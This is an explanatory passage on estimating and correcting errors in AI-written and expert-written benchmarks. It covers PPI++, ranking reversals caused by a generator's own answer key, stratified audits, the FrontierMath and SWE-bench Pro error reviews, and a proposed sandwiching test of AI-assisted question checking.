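If the AI's key is bad enough, using it adds more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for the AI's marks, where 0 leaves them out and 1 gives the formula above. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate in the example becomes 0.5 × 88 + 81 − 0.5 × 86 = 82%.

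*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions by estimating the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with most of the labels hidden. The researchers repeated the test 250 times, revealing a new random set of labels each time, and compared the estimates with the classifiers' accuracy on all the images. Both versions were about as precise as the ordinary method would have been with 50% more labels. The two versions gave similar scores, but PPI++ ranked the classifiers much more accurately.

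This is good evidence that the statistical method works, but the test was quite different from an AI-written law exam. The automatic predictions were each classifier's confidence in its own answers, not an answer key written by another model. A language model's confidence in legal answers, or its answer key, could be much less reliable.

AI marking may also save only a limited amount of expert work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites a paper whose title includes the phrase "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". If that limit applies, 200 expert answers combined with AI marking could be at most as useful as 400 expert answers alone, however many items the AI marks.

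Experts might also want to use early findings to choose which items to check next. This breaks the assumption of a fixed random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area relies on that assumption. Newer versions of the method allow for such choices, but a developer can't use the simple formula without accounting for how the experts picked the items.

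### How a 5% error rate can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A writes the answer key for a 1,000-item benchmark and gets 50 answers wrong. Model A repeats 40 of those wrong answers when it takes the benchmark, while model B, from another company, repeats five.

| Items marked right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On the 950 sound items | 800 | 815 |
| On the 50 faulty items, AI's key | 40 | 5 |
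| On the 50 faulty items, experts' key | 5 | 35 |
| Total by the AI's key | 840 | 820 |
| Total by the experts' key | 805 | 850 |

Model A leads by two points when the models are scored with the AI's answer key, but model B leads by 4.5 points when they are scored with the experts' key. A developer who reported only that 95% of the benchmark's answers were right would be accurate but would mislead anyone choosing between these models.

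Developers should therefore correct each model's score separately and recompute the ranking, because subtracting the same number of points from every model would leave A in front. But a random audit of 200 items would include only about ten of the faulty ones, and the corrected difference between A and B would have a margin of error of roughly five points. That is too wide to be confident that B is better.

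To compare two models on a multiple-choice test, experts can skip every item on which the models gave the same answer. Both models get the same mark on those items whatever the right answer is, so correcting the answer key can't change the gap between their scores. If the models disagree on 200 of the 1,000 items, checking those 200 would settle which did better on this test. It wouldn't give either model's true score, because both could be wrong on items where they agree.

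Errors may also cluster in the hardest items. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of 800 easy items and 17% of 200 hard ones. The overall error rate is still 5%. But if strong models get nearly all the easy items right, most of the differences between their scores come from the hard items, where the error rate is 17%.

A random sample of 200 would include about 40 hard items. In a stratified sample, the developers divide the items into groups and decide how many to take at random from each. Here they could take 100 from each group. If the experts find two errors in the easy group and 17 in the hard one, the overall estimate is:

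0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%

Each group's weight is its share of the benchmark. Without the weights, 19 errors in 200 items would suggest an error rate of 9.5%. The developers can apply the correction for scores within each group and combine the results in the same way. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* also cites work on a stratified form of prediction-powered inference for evaluating language models.

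Difficulty is a natural way to form the groups. Topic and generator are also useful when a benchmark has several of either, since a model may write sound questions about contracts and poor ones about organ donation. The developers should choose the groups before the experts start checking. They should take items from every group, even one that looks safe, because the number of errors in an unchecked group is unknown.

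Even after correction, some models will be too close to rank. Boyeau and colleagues treated two classifiers as tied when their confidence intervals overlapped, and they widened the intervals because they were comparing several classifiers at once. This rule is cautious, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the classifiers really differ, but it is better than reporting a winner that might change with a different sample of checked items.

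### Errors in benchmarks made by people

Benchmarks written by experts aren't reliably sound. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

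The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Errors were about as common in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) as in the other three (128 of 300).

If each of these errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical errors". It reports that every model scored higher on the new version but that the rankings stayed similar.

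A likely reason is that no tested model had written the faulty answers. When a mathematician makes a slip in a long calculation, a model is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer, so the error lowers the score of every model that can solve the problem. But a model that writes the answer key can raise its own score through its errors. An AI-written benchmark with a 5% error rate could therefore rank models less fairly than an expert-written one with a much higher error rate, though it would probably estimate most models' absolute scores more accurately.

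The people who originally vetted FrontierMath must have missed errors in problems they had looked at. With errors in 42% of the problems, reviewers who checked ten at random would have had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one error, provided they recognised it, so checking too few problems can't explain the errors. An expert who writes or reviews a problem can make a mistake in the solution or overlook a missing condition, and a second expert who follows the same reasoning may overlook it too.

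SWE-bench Pro is the programming benchmark that OpenAI recommended when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model has to add a feature without breaking the rest of the program, and tests hidden from the model check whether it succeeded. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

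OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks, based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. For each flagged task, AI agents explored the software and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

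The other 445 tasks got no deeper review, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed. OpenAI could have checked a random sample of these tasks. If engineers had found no faults in 60, up to about 5% of the 445 could still have been broken, which would add at most about 22 to the total. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit in which one person reviewed the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

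These figures are closer than they look, because OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the two estimates fall to about 25% and 23%, near the top of the independent auditor's range.

Lenient tests also help explain how a model could score 80.3% when the engineers considered only 65.9% of the tasks sound. At least 14 points of that score must have come from tasks they called broken. Even if the model passed every task with lenient tests, about five points would remain unexplained. To score those points, it would have had to guess or remember requirements that the tasks didn't state, unless the engineers were too quick to call those tasks broken.

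These rates can't be compared directly with the error rates for AI-written benchmarks. Online workers judged about 5% of AutoBencher's answers wrong, but they didn't spend hours on each question or use AI agents to investigate it. The same kind of audit might find many more errors in AI-written benchmarks, so FrontierMath's 42% doesn't show that language models make fewer errors than mathematicians when writing benchmarks.

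### A sandwiching test for the checkers

OpenAI argues that AI agents make it practical to find faults that previously took too much effort to look for. If that is right, people with little expertise might use AI to do most of the checking, while experts focus on a small random sample. Sandwiching is a way to test whether this division of work is reliable.

Researchers would start with a large set of AI-written questions, for example on medical law. A panel of lawyers would decide which ones were sound, but their decisions would stay hidden until the end. Several groups would then check the same questions:

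- People with no legal training would work alone, without law books or the help of a lawyer.
- Similar people would work with an AI model, which they could question as they liked.
- The AI model would check the questions by itself.
- Lawyers who weren't on the panel would check them too, to show how well an expert does.

Each group would accept or reject every question, state its confidence and explain any fault it found. The researchers would count how many bad questions each group caught and how many good ones it rejected. They would need both counts because a group could catch every bad question by rejecting all the questions, which would leave none for the benchmark.

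The invented results below are for 1,000 questions, of which 100 are bad.

| Checker | Bad questions caught | Good questions rejected | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 30 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 8.4% |
| AI alone | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 4.7% |
| Non-experts with AI | 75 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 2.9% |
| Lawyers | 90 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 1.1% |

In this case, the non-experts working with the AI caught more errors and rejected fewer good questions than the AI alone. If they had only matched the AI, developers could have saved the cost of employing them. The test should also include an AI helper from a different developer than the generator's, because a related model may share the generator's mistakes.

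The good questions that were rejected also need to be examined, because if most of them are hard, the checking makes the benchmark easier even as it removes errors. An AI that can't solve a hard question may conclude that the answer key is wrong, and a non-expert would have trouble showing that the key is right.

There is evidence that AI can help people find faults in simpler work. According to Recchia and colleagues, people in OpenAI's 2022 study of summaries found about 50% more flaws when they saw a model's criticisms. But those people could judge a summary without specialist training. It is much less clear whether the same kind of help would let them find a legal exception that neither the question nor its source text mentions.

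OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is closer in subject, since it compared AI-assisted checking with expert checking. The engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis, and they also found 74% of the faults that the agents' review identified. But a researcher at an AI company isn't a non-expert, and there was no hidden reference to show which review was right when they disagreed. The engineers may have found 49 faults that the other review missed, or they may have been stricter about what counts as broken.

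A sandwiching test would need many bad questions. Even with 100 of them, the difference between catching 60 and catching 75 is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, the panel would have to review about 2,000 questions to find 100 bad ones. Researchers could save time by using the annotated solutions in *FindTheFlaws* or by inserting errors, though inserted errors may be easier to find than those a generator makes itself.

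The share of bad questions also matters. People will probably stay alert if they find a fault in every second item, but they may start approving everything if they find a fault in only one in 20. A group that does well on a set with many errors should therefore repeat the work on a set where errors are as rare as in a real benchmark.
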